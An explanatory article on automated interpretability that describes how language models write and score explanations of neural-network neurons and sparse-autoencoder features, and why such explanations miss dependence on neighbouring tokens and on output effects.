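# Where language-model explanations of neural-network features fall short: neighbouring tokens, output effects and the problem of checking

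## How does a language model explain a feature, and how is the explanation graded?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of internal units, sometimes millions. Training determines their roles, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. They used to do this by hand, gathering the passages on which a unit was most active and looking for what the passages had in common. Modern models have too many units for that. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to write explanations and score them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives a short explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Much later work follows the same general procedure but changes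 its parts.

### What a feature is

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token, it predicts the next one using only the tokens up to that point.

For each token, a language model keeps an internal vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes along the way; GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers. A neuron's value at a given token is its activation there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the output matrix, a table of weights with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, raw scores for each possible next token, which a fixed formula converts into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about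 2.7.

Single neurons are often poor units of description. Many respond to several unrelated things, and the usual account of why is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so that the concepts have to share space. Researchers call this superposition. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo it. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large learned set. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal vector at token position $x$:

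$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x)-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat\phi(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. The SAE learns the weights $W$ and the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum on the right rebuilds the original vector by adding each active feature's direction $d_i$, scaled by its activation. There are many more features ($m$) than entries in the vector, but only a few are active at any one token. The same explanation methods apply to neurons and SAE directions, and "feature" covers both.

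A feature therefore has two sides. Its activation depends on $f_i$, and so on the text so far and what earlier layers have computed from it. Its effect depends on $d_i$, the vector it adds for later layers to use, which affects the logits through those layers. A neuron has the same two sides in its incoming and outgoing weights. We can know one side of a feature thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

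### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL as the subject model and used GPT-4 in two separate roles, explainer and simulator. The explainer wrote an explanation of a neuron, and the simulator used it to make predictions.

According to *Automated Interpretability*, university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), OpenAI's team ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL, recorded the neuron's activation at every token, and kept the excerpts with the highest activations. These led to better explanations than randomly chosen excerpts. The pipeline then sets negative activations to zero, scales the rest from 0 to 10 and rounds them to whole numbers. The explainer, GPT-4, receives five excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to Zhang and Wang, in a prompt that lists one token per line with its number beside it. If the neuron is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens,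 a modified prompt picks out the non-zero pairs, so that long runs of zeros do not hide the pattern. GPT-4 answers with a short phrase, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*.

The grading comes next. GPT-4, now as the simulator, gets the explanation and some new text, without any activations. For every token it predicts a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations. With $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages over all the tokens in the test:

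$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the simulated numbers rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Take the explanation about movies and entertainment, a test sentence of six tokens, and invented numbers:

| Token | She | watched | the | film | again | yesterday |
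|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The products of the paired deviations from that average sum to 56. The squared deviations sum to 62 for the real row and 56 for the simulated row, so $r = 56/\sqrt{62 \times 56} \approx 0.95$. The simulator predicted too high an activation on "watched" and missed the faint activation on "again", but neither error lowers the score much because the peak on "film" contributes most of the sum. Doubling every simulated number would not change the score, but moving the simulated row one token to the right would lower it to about −0.27, even though the sentence is still about a film.

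The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a real example of a good match, in which GPT-4 explained a GPT-2 neuron as active on citations. The survey treats the explanation as accurate because the simulated and real activations agreed closely on an old-fashioned passage about anointing things with cedar and storing them in earthenware jars.

The choice of test text has a large effect on the score. Zhang and Wang describe "random-only" scoring, which uses five random excerpts, and "top-and-random" scoring, which mixes five of the neuron's strongest excerpts with five random ones. Because most neurons are seldom active, the random excerpts alone may contain little to predict. Adding the strongest excerpts gives steadier scores but biases them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity checks on 18 grading metrics, and Pearson correlation passed while top-and-random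 sampling failed.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how large the bias can be, using 400 of the neurons in OpenAI's public release, which lists each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout those five excerpts and none elsewhere reaches an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's published simulations average 0.160 on the same neurons. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which gives it an advantage, and GPT-4 couldn't see the ordering, so the comparison isn't evidence that GPT-4 took this shortcut. But it does mean that a simulator can get a fair part of the available score by recognising the right sort of passage, without placing the activation on the right token.

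Even with that help, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged in its summary. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of about 0.15, with lower scores in later layers. A little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the excerpts that activate it most strongly. OpenAI also said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower for larger subject models.

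A low score can have several causes. The neuron may have no short description, GPT-4 may have missed one that exists, or the simulator may have misapplied a good one. There is some evidence for each. OpenAI found that human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and Atkinson and Feucht note that the simulator also fell short of human performance. The evidence about the neurons comes from an OpenAI experiment that searched for combinations of neurons that would be easier to explain, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the combination to fit it. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random text, against 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. Some of that gain comes from the method, because the search optimised each direction against the score itself. Still, such a wide gap would be hard to explain if neurons were the right unit, and it is part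 of the case for moving to SAEs.

Explanations with high scores can still be unfaithful. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited neurons that GPT-4's own grading had placed in the top 0.6%. They treated each explanation as a prediction of where the neuron is active, compared it with the neuron's actual activity, and judged the explanations far from faithful.

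### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. SAEs made this a bigger problem, since they replace each layer's neurons with a much larger number of features. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. In July 2024 the group described two ways of grading that need only yes-or-no answers, and put the cost of the same job at about $1,300. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) develops both in full. According to Zhang and Wang, EleutherAI's system and OpenAI's dominate current practice.

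Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate text on which the feature is active from text on which it is not. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so the task is mostly to predict whether it is active at all. An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it covers every activation but also many places where the feature is off. The explanation "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it leaves out "won't". Simulation scoring overrates the broad explanation when the test text contains few cases of "stop" on which the feature is off, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

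In detection, the scorer sees the explanation and five excerpts in shuffled order, with nothing marked. It labels each excerpt 1 if it contains what the explanation describes and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt includes a worked example with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A line about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1, and a line about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0. Detection is more forgiving than simulation in that the scorer does not have to locate the feature on any particular word.

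Fuzzing also tests whether the explanation identifies the tokens on which the feature activates. The scorer again gets the explanation and five excerpts, but now some tokens in each excerpt are in double angle brackets, and the scorer judges whether every bracketed token fits the explanation. With the football explanation, the Gronkowski line with "tight end" in brackets is correct. A line about offensive line coaches is wrong if the brackets enclose "about" and "men", even though the subject of the sentence is football. EleutherAI's original version takes seven activating excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, brackets the active tokens in five of them, and brackets randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two.

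Researchers usually summarize either test with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases that the scorer accepts and the share of false cases that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. In the experiments of Paulo and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both, and explanations for an SAE with random weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The explanations carry information about the features but leave a good deal out.

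These scores depend partly on which excerpts the explainer is given. The explainer in this pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B, gets 40 excerpts of 32 tokens as ordinary running text, with the active tokens in brackets and their strengths listed underneath. Excerpts from the whole range of activations lead to higher scores on average than the strongest excerpts alone, but not for every feature. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The wider sample added "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and fuzzing accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the strongest excerpts led to a clear description of food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a confused explanation about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.57.

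The costs are as follows, for 100 excerpts per feature, in the estimates of Paulo and colleagues:

| Grade | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B as scorer | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
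| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

One-pass simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens of its own prompt, which the providers of the strongest closed models do not release. Scoring with such a model through its public interface therefore requires simulating one token at a time, which costs roughly thirty times as much as detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues also tested a much cheaper grade, which compares numerical representations of the explanation and of the excerpts and costs about $50 per 100,000 features.

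To test whether the cheap grades match human judgement, the researchers asked people to rate how well explanations fit excerpts, using 81 explanations and 700 excerpts. The four options ranged from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation. The researchers then compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59 and the $50 grade at 0.32. With 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead over simulation is small enough to be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that fuzzing and detection match human ratings about as well as simulation does and cost far less. None of these correlations is high enough for a grade to replace human judgement of a single feature.

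The grades also disagree with one another. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the active words (such as "is") specifically enough for the scorer to judge whether the right words were bracketed, but it was far too vague about the sentences in which those words activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily tell a bracketed link from other bracketed text, but predicting which part of the link is active is hard. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one grade.

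In both tests, the false cases are usually too easy to reject. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random excerpt without the feature is usually unrelated to it, and even a vague explanation is enough to reject the excerpt. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random excerpts cannot distinguish a feature that responds to a word from one that responds to that word only in a particular context.

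Chen also found that the way pipelines build test items can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their explanations, stores fuzzing results in which the activating excerpts are 17 tokens long and the peak is nearly always on the ninth token. Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the actual scoring. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. Under a more cautious assumption about the false cases, the rule scores 0.880. In the few items where the position and the right answer disagreed, the models rarely followed the position, so they may well have been judging the explanation. Even so, a fuzzing score is hard to interpret without knowing what such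 a rule would score on the same items. To remove the position cue, Chen tested simulation on passages cut at random points. A commercial scoring model reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so an explanation does help to predict activations without that cue.

The original method is still available alongside these newer grades. Neuronpedia lists OpenAI's prompt of tokens and activations as *oai_token-act-pair*, with later models such as GPT-4o as explainers.

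All of these steps, from selecting excerpts to computing the final score, use only text and activations, not the logits that the subject model outputs after the feature has made its contribution. Bills and colleagues did compare their scores with a more compute-intensive check that replaces a neuron's activations and measures the change in output, and Paulo and colleagues propose an intervention score of their own, but neither is part of the routine procedure. OpenAI pointed out this gap in 2023, using the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The top excerpts would look the same in both cases, and "periods" would score highly as an explanation of either neuron.

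## Why do explainers miss features that depend on neighbouring tokens?

Pipelines record a feature's activation on single tokens, but the reason for the activation often lies in the surrounding tokens. For example, a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" depends on earlier text. Other features activate on many different tokens that seem to have only the following token in common. This next-token pattern needs a different kind of explanation, because the subject model has not yet read the next token when it computes the feature.

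Both problems came up in OpenAI's 2023 project. The contributions list in Bills and colleagues' paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad, and Dan Mossing with experiments on "next token explanations".

### What a feature can depend on

At each position, a layer of the subject model combines information from that position and the ones before it. Nothing flows back from later tokens. With $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens up to position $t$, the activation of a feature at $t$ is therefore

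$$a_t = g(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

where $g$ stands for everything the model and the SAE compute along the way. The next token, $x_{t+1}$, is not among the inputs. Take two texts that both begin "We went out in spite", and suppose that one continues with "of the rain" and the other with a misprint. The activation on "spite" is the same in both, whatever the feature.

If a feature is nevertheless active mostly before "of", the link has to run through the earlier text. The feature is active after certain beginnings, and "of" often follows those beginnings. For any token $w$:

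$$P(x_{t+1}=w \mid a_t>0)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,P(x_{t+1}=w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;\big|\;a_t>0\,\big]$$

The left side is the share of the feature's active positions that are followed by $w$. The right side is the average probability of $w$ at those positions, given only the text up to each one. The two are equal because that text already determines the activation, so the feature adds no information about the next token beyond that text.

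Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active equally often on "spite", "instead" and "because", and that "of" follows these words 98%, 60% and 22% of the time. Someone reading the excerpts will notice that "of" follows the feature's active tokens 60% of the time. But "active before 'of'" is a poor explanation. The feature is also active on "because" in "because it rained", and it may well be inactive before an unexpected "of". A better explanation would describe the words the feature is active on, for example as words that often introduce a phrase with "of".

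Activations alone can't show why a feature responds to these beginnings. It may respond to something about their grammar, or it may help the model predict "of", in which case it should also raise the logit of "of". Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that features in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, specialise in predicting output tokens, so next-token patterns are probably most common there.

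A token can carry information about the text after it, because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works on the whole text before the model reads any of it. For example, if the vocabulary has a token for "78", then a "7" standing alone is almost certainly not followed by an 8. The formula for $a_t$ still holds, since this information is in $x_t$ itself, but a person reading the excerpt is unlikely to think of it.

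We can test whether a feature depends on earlier text by keeping the active token and changing what comes before it. Changing what comes after it won't help, because later tokens can't affect the activation. If an explanation links the feature to a particular next token, the informative texts are those where that token was likely but a different one followed.

### How the prompt draws the explainer to the active token

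In OpenAI's list of tokens and activations, an excerpt for the "don't stop" feature might read "please 0, don't 0, stop 9, the 0, music 0". The feature activates on "stop" because "don't" comes before it, but the activation listed for "don't" is 0. For rarely active features like this one, the prompt also includes a list of only the non-zero pairs, which contains "stop" once for every excerpt and never contains "don't".

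In EleutherAI's bracketed text, "don't" appears right beside "stop". In one version of its prompt, EleutherAI also asks the explainer to list interesting "activating and contextual tokens" before it answers. This makes earlier words easier to notice. In the sample reasoning that EleutherAI published, the explainer lists the activating and previous tokens but not the next ones.

Neither format includes text where the same word occurs but the feature is inactive, which is the evidence that would help most. All the excerpts come from places where the feature is active. "The word 'stop'" and "'stop' after a negative" both fit every excerpt, so the shorter explanation is the natural one to write.

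The usual grading often fails to correct the mistake. Suppose the word "stop" occurs 100 times in a collection of text, and the feature is active on 20 of them, 12 after "don't" and 8 after "won't". The scorer has to tell these 20 cases from excerpts where the feature is off. Those can be random excerpts, which almost never contain "stop", or the 80 others that do contain it.

| Explanation | Precision among the 100 | Recall | Balanced accuracy, random false cases | Balanced accuracy, false cases with "stop" |
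|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad explanation ties with the correct one and beats the narrow one when the false cases are random, but it does no better than guessing on the harder false cases.

EleutherAI suggested several ways to get harder cases, such as replacing the active word with a synonym or having a fill-in-the-blank model rewrite the words around it. It also tried taking false cases from features with similar directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that tend to occur together.

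EleutherAI also had a language model read each explanation and write ten examples that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, none of the examples did. EleutherAI suggested that the model may have been poor at writing examples, or that the explanation may have left out critical context. The "stop" feature shows how missing context could cause this, since a model told only that the feature responds to "stop" has little reason to put "don't" in front of it.

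Explanations of real features can be both too broad and too narrow. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for the explanations that GPT-4 had scored most highly. About a third of the text that should have activated the neurons according to the explanations did not, and the explanations missed half of the text that did. Neighbouring tokens can't account for all of these errors, because an explanation can also be wrong about the active word itself.

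Neuronpedia displays recent explanations for each of its prompts. One prompt, *np_max-act*, gives the explainer the tokens and texts that activate a feature most strongly and requires a concise answer. For one feature of Gemma 3 27B, the answer was "common words or tokens", which would fit almost any text. For a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, it was "Bro", from a text that opens with the name Brooks Kubik. That explanation identifies the active token but doesn't specify whether the feature responds to every "Bro" or only to one at the start of a text.

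The explanation also depends on which model writes it. Two models explained the same feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B using Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, which attempts to replicate an Anthropic prompt. The displayed text is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanation was "con", a piece of a word, and GPT-4.1 nano's was "science/tech", the general subject of the text. Neuronpedia also has two differing explanations of a neuron in GPT-2 small, both generated with OpenAI's original prompt. GPT-4 Turbo described words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 combined mentions of a particular basketball player with runs of repeated numerals. Neither explanation has a score on the site, so we can't tell which is more accurate.

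### The coffee features

The most direct evidence about context comes from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which changed the words around the active token. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, with explanations written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Across the model's 32 layers, more than 150 features had explanations that mentioned coffee.

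One feature in layer 18 had the explanation "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". When Ronge and colleagues tested the feature on short phrases, it was active mainly on whatever came after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison". It was inactive on "coffee" alone. The explanation is too broad, because most mentions of a drink don't activate the feature, and too narrow, because the feature also activates on words that don't name ordinary drinks.

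In ordinary text, the word after "cup of" or "drank" is nearly always a drink, which could explain o4-mini's mistake. An explainer given only natural excerpts sees words like "coffee" and "wine" marked as active, and more excerpts of the same sort would only strengthen the impression that the feature responds to drinks. It takes an unnatural phrase like "cup of poison" to test whether the feature responds to the drink or to the words before it.

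The missing context probably distorted another test in the same study. For each of five coffee features in layer 18, the researchers chose ten phrases that matched its explanation, such as "Pinot Noir", "Sauvignon Blanc" and "Cold brew" for the drinks feature. They scaled each feature's activations by its own maximum and added them up. On the drinks phrases, the drinks feature scored 0.48, while three of the other features scored 1.89, 2.58 and 3.38. Ronge and colleagues concluded that explanations are a poor way to tell the features apart. But the drinks feature probably also scored low because its phrases did not include "cup of".

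Two other features behaved differently, although their explanations sound much alike:

- "Topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" belongs to a feature in layer 17 that is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" and silent on "Africa" in "zebras from Africa". It depends on context, in a way that the explanation makes fairly easy to guess.
- "Mentions of coffee and related terms" belongs to a feature in layer 18 that is active on "coffee" even after a string of nonsense letters.

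Nobody could tell from the three explanations which feature needs a particular phrase, which needs a subject and which needs only the word.

Some explanations in the study err in the other direction, adding a context that the feature doesn't need. O4-mini described one feature as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but the feature was as active on "exposure" in a sentence about a photographer's camera settings as in a passage about loud noise. Another feature, explained as "references to coffee", responded to the token "coff", including the one in "coffin". A feature for "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals". With word fragments like these, the explainer sees the whole word, whereas the model computes the feature's activation on "coff" before it reads the rest.

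One of the study's successful explanations was for a feature that responds to the phrase "would have". The feature activated most strongly on "have" after "would", and less on "could have" and "would be", much as the explanation implied. The phrase is nearly always the same, which probably makes the pattern easier to spot. Explainers seem to have more trouble when several different phrases can trigger the same feature, though the evidence for this is only a few examples.

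Ronge and colleagues describe their results as examples that caution against hasty generalisation, and say they lacked the resources for a representative study. They picked the features and test phrases by hand, and considered only a few words of context at a time. Their results show that explanations can completely hide a dependence on context, but not how often this happens.

EleutherAI tried to count the simplest cases in a random sample of 1,000 features from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2. It first looked for features that ignore context, keeping those with no more than twenty different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then placed each of these tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature was still active. A substantial portion of the features in the early layers passed. EleutherAI also searched for features with no more than twenty different tokens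 before the active one, and found only a handful.

The search would find the "stop" feature, because only "don't" and "won't" come before it. It would miss a feature that follows any of a few hundred verbs, or one that depends on a phrase five tokens back. The search therefore shows that dependence on a short list of immediately preceding tokens is rare in GPT-2, but not how common other kinds of dependence are.

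### What it costs to be one token off

Next-token patterns cause a more specific error, in which the explainer describes the token after the active one. Suppose a feature is active only on "spite" in the sentence "We went out in spite of the rain last night". Because "of" recurs in the excerpts, the explainer writes "the word 'of'". The scorer then marks only "of" and misses "spite".

Correlation ignores scale, so we can set the real activation on "spite" and the simulated one on "of" to 1. Both rows then average 0.1. On "spite" the deviations from the average are 0.9 and −0.1, and on "of" they are −0.1 and 0.9, so each of these two tokens contributes −0.09 to the sum of products. The other eight tokens contribute 0.01 each. The squared deviations in each row sum to 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. Hence

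$$r=\frac{-0.09-0.09+8\times 0.01}{0.90}=\frac{-0.10}{0.90}=-\frac{1}{9}\approx -0.11$$

The scorer would have got exactly the same result by marking "rain". For a text of $n$ tokens, the value is $-1/(n-1)$, so in a 64-token excerpt it is about −0.016, in effect zero. Simulation scoring gives no credit for a near miss. It does reward hedging:

| Tokens the scorer marks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| "spite" | 1.00 |
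| "spite of" | 0.67 |
| "in spite of" | 0.51 |
| "of" | −0.11 |

An explainer that names the whole phrase gets about half the maximum score without identifying which word the feature responds to, while one that finds the pattern but places it one token too late scores zero.

The shift doesn't affect detection, because the scorer judges the excerpt as a whole and "of" is in it. It may affect fuzzing, where the brackets are around "spite" and a strict scorer with the explanation "the word 'of'" will reject the example. If the scorer rejects every correctly bracketed example, its balanced accuracy can't exceed 0.5, and it will be lower whenever the randomly placed brackets of a false case land on "of". A lenient scorer might accept the neighbouring word. High detection scores with chance-level fuzzing scores are therefore one sign that an explanation is off by one token, though an explanation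 that gets only the subject of the text right would lead to the same scores.

If the explainer gets the position right and writes "the word before 'of'", the scorer in detection and fuzzing can check the next word because it sees the whole excerpt. The subject model had not seen that token when it processed the word before it, so a good score confirms the regularity in the text without showing what the feature responds to. One-pass simulation has the opposite problem because the scorer also reads left to right. If the prompt contains the test text only once, the scorer must predict the activation on "spite" before it reads "of", so it has to guess the next word, as the subject model did.

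### Explanations that take the next token into account

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried explaining neurons by the tokens that follow their activations, to see whether this improved the scores. They compared the method with baselines based on token weights and token lookup, which use only what the current token indicates about the activation. According to Liu and Deng, predicting next tokens "generally failed to meet the baseline" on these neurons. They note that this is consistent with the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things, and take it as a reason to try the same idea on SAE features.

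Their account is plausible, since a neuron with several roles has no single kind of next token, but they did not test it against alternatives. The average over many neurons would look much the same if next-token explanations worked well for a minority, for instance in the late layers, and badly for the rest. The scorer's difficulty with tokens it has not yet read could also have lowered the scores. The result is therefore evidence against next-token explanations as a general replacement for the ordinary kind, but much weaker evidence against using them on features that show the pattern.

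A newer approach is to give the explainer both kinds of evidence and let it choose. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* supplies four lists: the most strongly activating tokens, the token after each of them, the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, and the texts themselves. Under the rules, which the explainer repeats in its reasoning, the answer should be 3 to 20 words long and may describe tokens that follow or precede certain others, but should not simply list tokens.

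The second list puts the next tokens side by side, which makes any regularity among them easy to see, but often there is no obvious one. Neuronpedia displays twenty recent explanations from this prompt, all by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, for features in layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B. Two of them, "'one' followed by common words" and "closing parenthesis followed by character", mention what comes next. Common words follow "one" nearly everywhere, and some character follows nearly every closing parenthesis, so the additions rule out almost nothing. Another explanation, "Mistborn, Stature, blowers", is a list, which the rules forbid, and its three words share no evident meaning.

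For one of the twenty features, the published explanation is the explainer's unfinished reasoning, which breaks off at "Let's reconsider". The feature activated most strongly on "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" (four times), "time" (twice) and "DIAG". The tokens after them included "has", "must", "state", "Multi", a closing parenthesis and some percent signs. The explainer sorted the active tokens into categories such as a place name, part of a greeting and a pronoun, then did the same with the tokens that followed. It tried "Specific Word + Expected Next Element", which is true of any text, and rejected a later attempt as too abstract.

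The explainer had also identified "has" and "must" as verbs. Since "is" was among the tokens with raised logits, the feature may relate to a subject whose verb comes next. That reading would not explain "Multi" or the percent signs.

Another published explanation on Neuronpedia shows the explainer losing its way in the lists themselves. These are the six pairs, with the texts they come from:

| Active token | Next token | Source text |
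|---|---|---|
| itt | in | "melittin", a peptide |
| of | EGF | "high concentration of EGF" |
| to | study | "aimed to study the effect" |
| Q | : | "Q: Download a zip archive" |
| Sho | oting | "Shooting at the 2012 Summer Paralympics" |
| Pak | Tong | "Pak Tong-chun", a diplomat |

The explainer matched "of" with both "EGF" and "study", and "to" with the colon and "oting". It looked for "itt" in the bacterium name "Acinetobacter", which doesn't contain it. It then proposed that the feature detects the beginnings of phrases and names, and went back over the lists without settling on an answer. The proposal may be partly right, since three of the six active tokens are the first or middle piece of an unfinished word or name, but "of" and "to" don't fit it very well. A better explainer might find the pattern, or the feature may have no short description. Six pairs are too few to tell.

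In another case the explainer did find an answer, but the list of next tokens seems to have made it worse. The strongest tokens for one feature on Neuronpedia all come from the titles of well-known works, such as "Importance" in *The Importance of Being Earnest*, "Kill" in *To Kill a Mockingbird* and "Silence" in *The Silence of the Lambs*. The next tokens were "of", "a", "of" and similar small words. The explainer settled on "famous titles and their continuation", and wrongly described the active tokens as the first words of titles. The continuation can't be part of what activates the feature, and the next tokens have little in common except that they come from titles. The pattern is in the earlier text, since most of the active tokens are the second word of the title, often the point at which a reader could begin to guess the rest. "The second or third word of a famous title" would be a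 better explanation, and it would be easy to test with titles that nobody has heard of.

Some failures on Neuronpedia have nothing to do with neighbouring tokens. For one feature of Gemma 3 12B, the published explanation is a message from the explainer that its lists appear to be incomplete. The site has no known activations for that feature, so the explainer probably had nothing to explain.

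## When is a feature better described by its effect on the output?

A feature's activations can't show whether a feature that is active where "of" is likely helps the model write "of". Some features are much easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues call these output features, which they define as features that cause some property of the model's output that is easy to explain in natural language. An input feature is easy to describe by the text that activates it.

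### Active where a word is likely, or making the word likely

Take a feature and a word $w$. If the feature is active where $w$ is likely to come next, then

$$P(x_{t+1}=w \mid a_t>0) > P(x_{t+1}=w)$$

This is a fact about text, and we can check it by counting. If the feature makes $w$ more likely, then

$$p(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) > p_{a_t=0}(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $p$ is the subject model's probability for $w$, and $p_{a_t=0}$ is its probability when a researcher sets the feature to zero at that token and runs the rest of the model as usual. Counting can't establish the feature's effect on this probability, because that depends on what would happen if the feature were off.

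For a feature near the end of the model, the weights provide an estimate. The feature adds $a_t d_i$ to the internal vector, so it changes the logit of $w$ by about $a_t\,(u_w \cdot d_i)$, where $u_w$ is the row of the output matrix for $w$. The estimate ignores the final normalization, a step that rescales the vector just before the output matrix. Suppose that three invented features all have an activation of 5 on "and" in "peanut butter and", where "jelly" is a likely next word:

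| Role of the feature | $u_w \cdot d_i$ for "jelly" | Change in logit | Odds of "jelly" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict "jelly" | 0.4 | +2 | 7.4 |
| Marks the text as being about food | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Holds back an overconfident guess | −0.2 | −1 | 0.37 |

All three features are active before "jelly". If their activations are the same everywhere, an explainer will get the same excerpts for each, although only one makes "jelly" more likely.

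### The neuron that predicts "an"

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, is one of the clearest real cases of a feature better described by its effect on the output. The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it has written the word that decides the choice. In one test, the prompt was a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model predicted "an" with a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicted "a".

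They then used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They reran the lemon prompt, giving a single neuron the activation it had on the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original gap between the logits of "an" and "a" came back. Patching neuron 892 restored 50% of the gap and patching all of layer 31 restored 49%, so this one neuron accounts for about as much of the gap as its entire layer. The neuron's output weights are consistent with this, since they match "an" far better than they match most other tokens.

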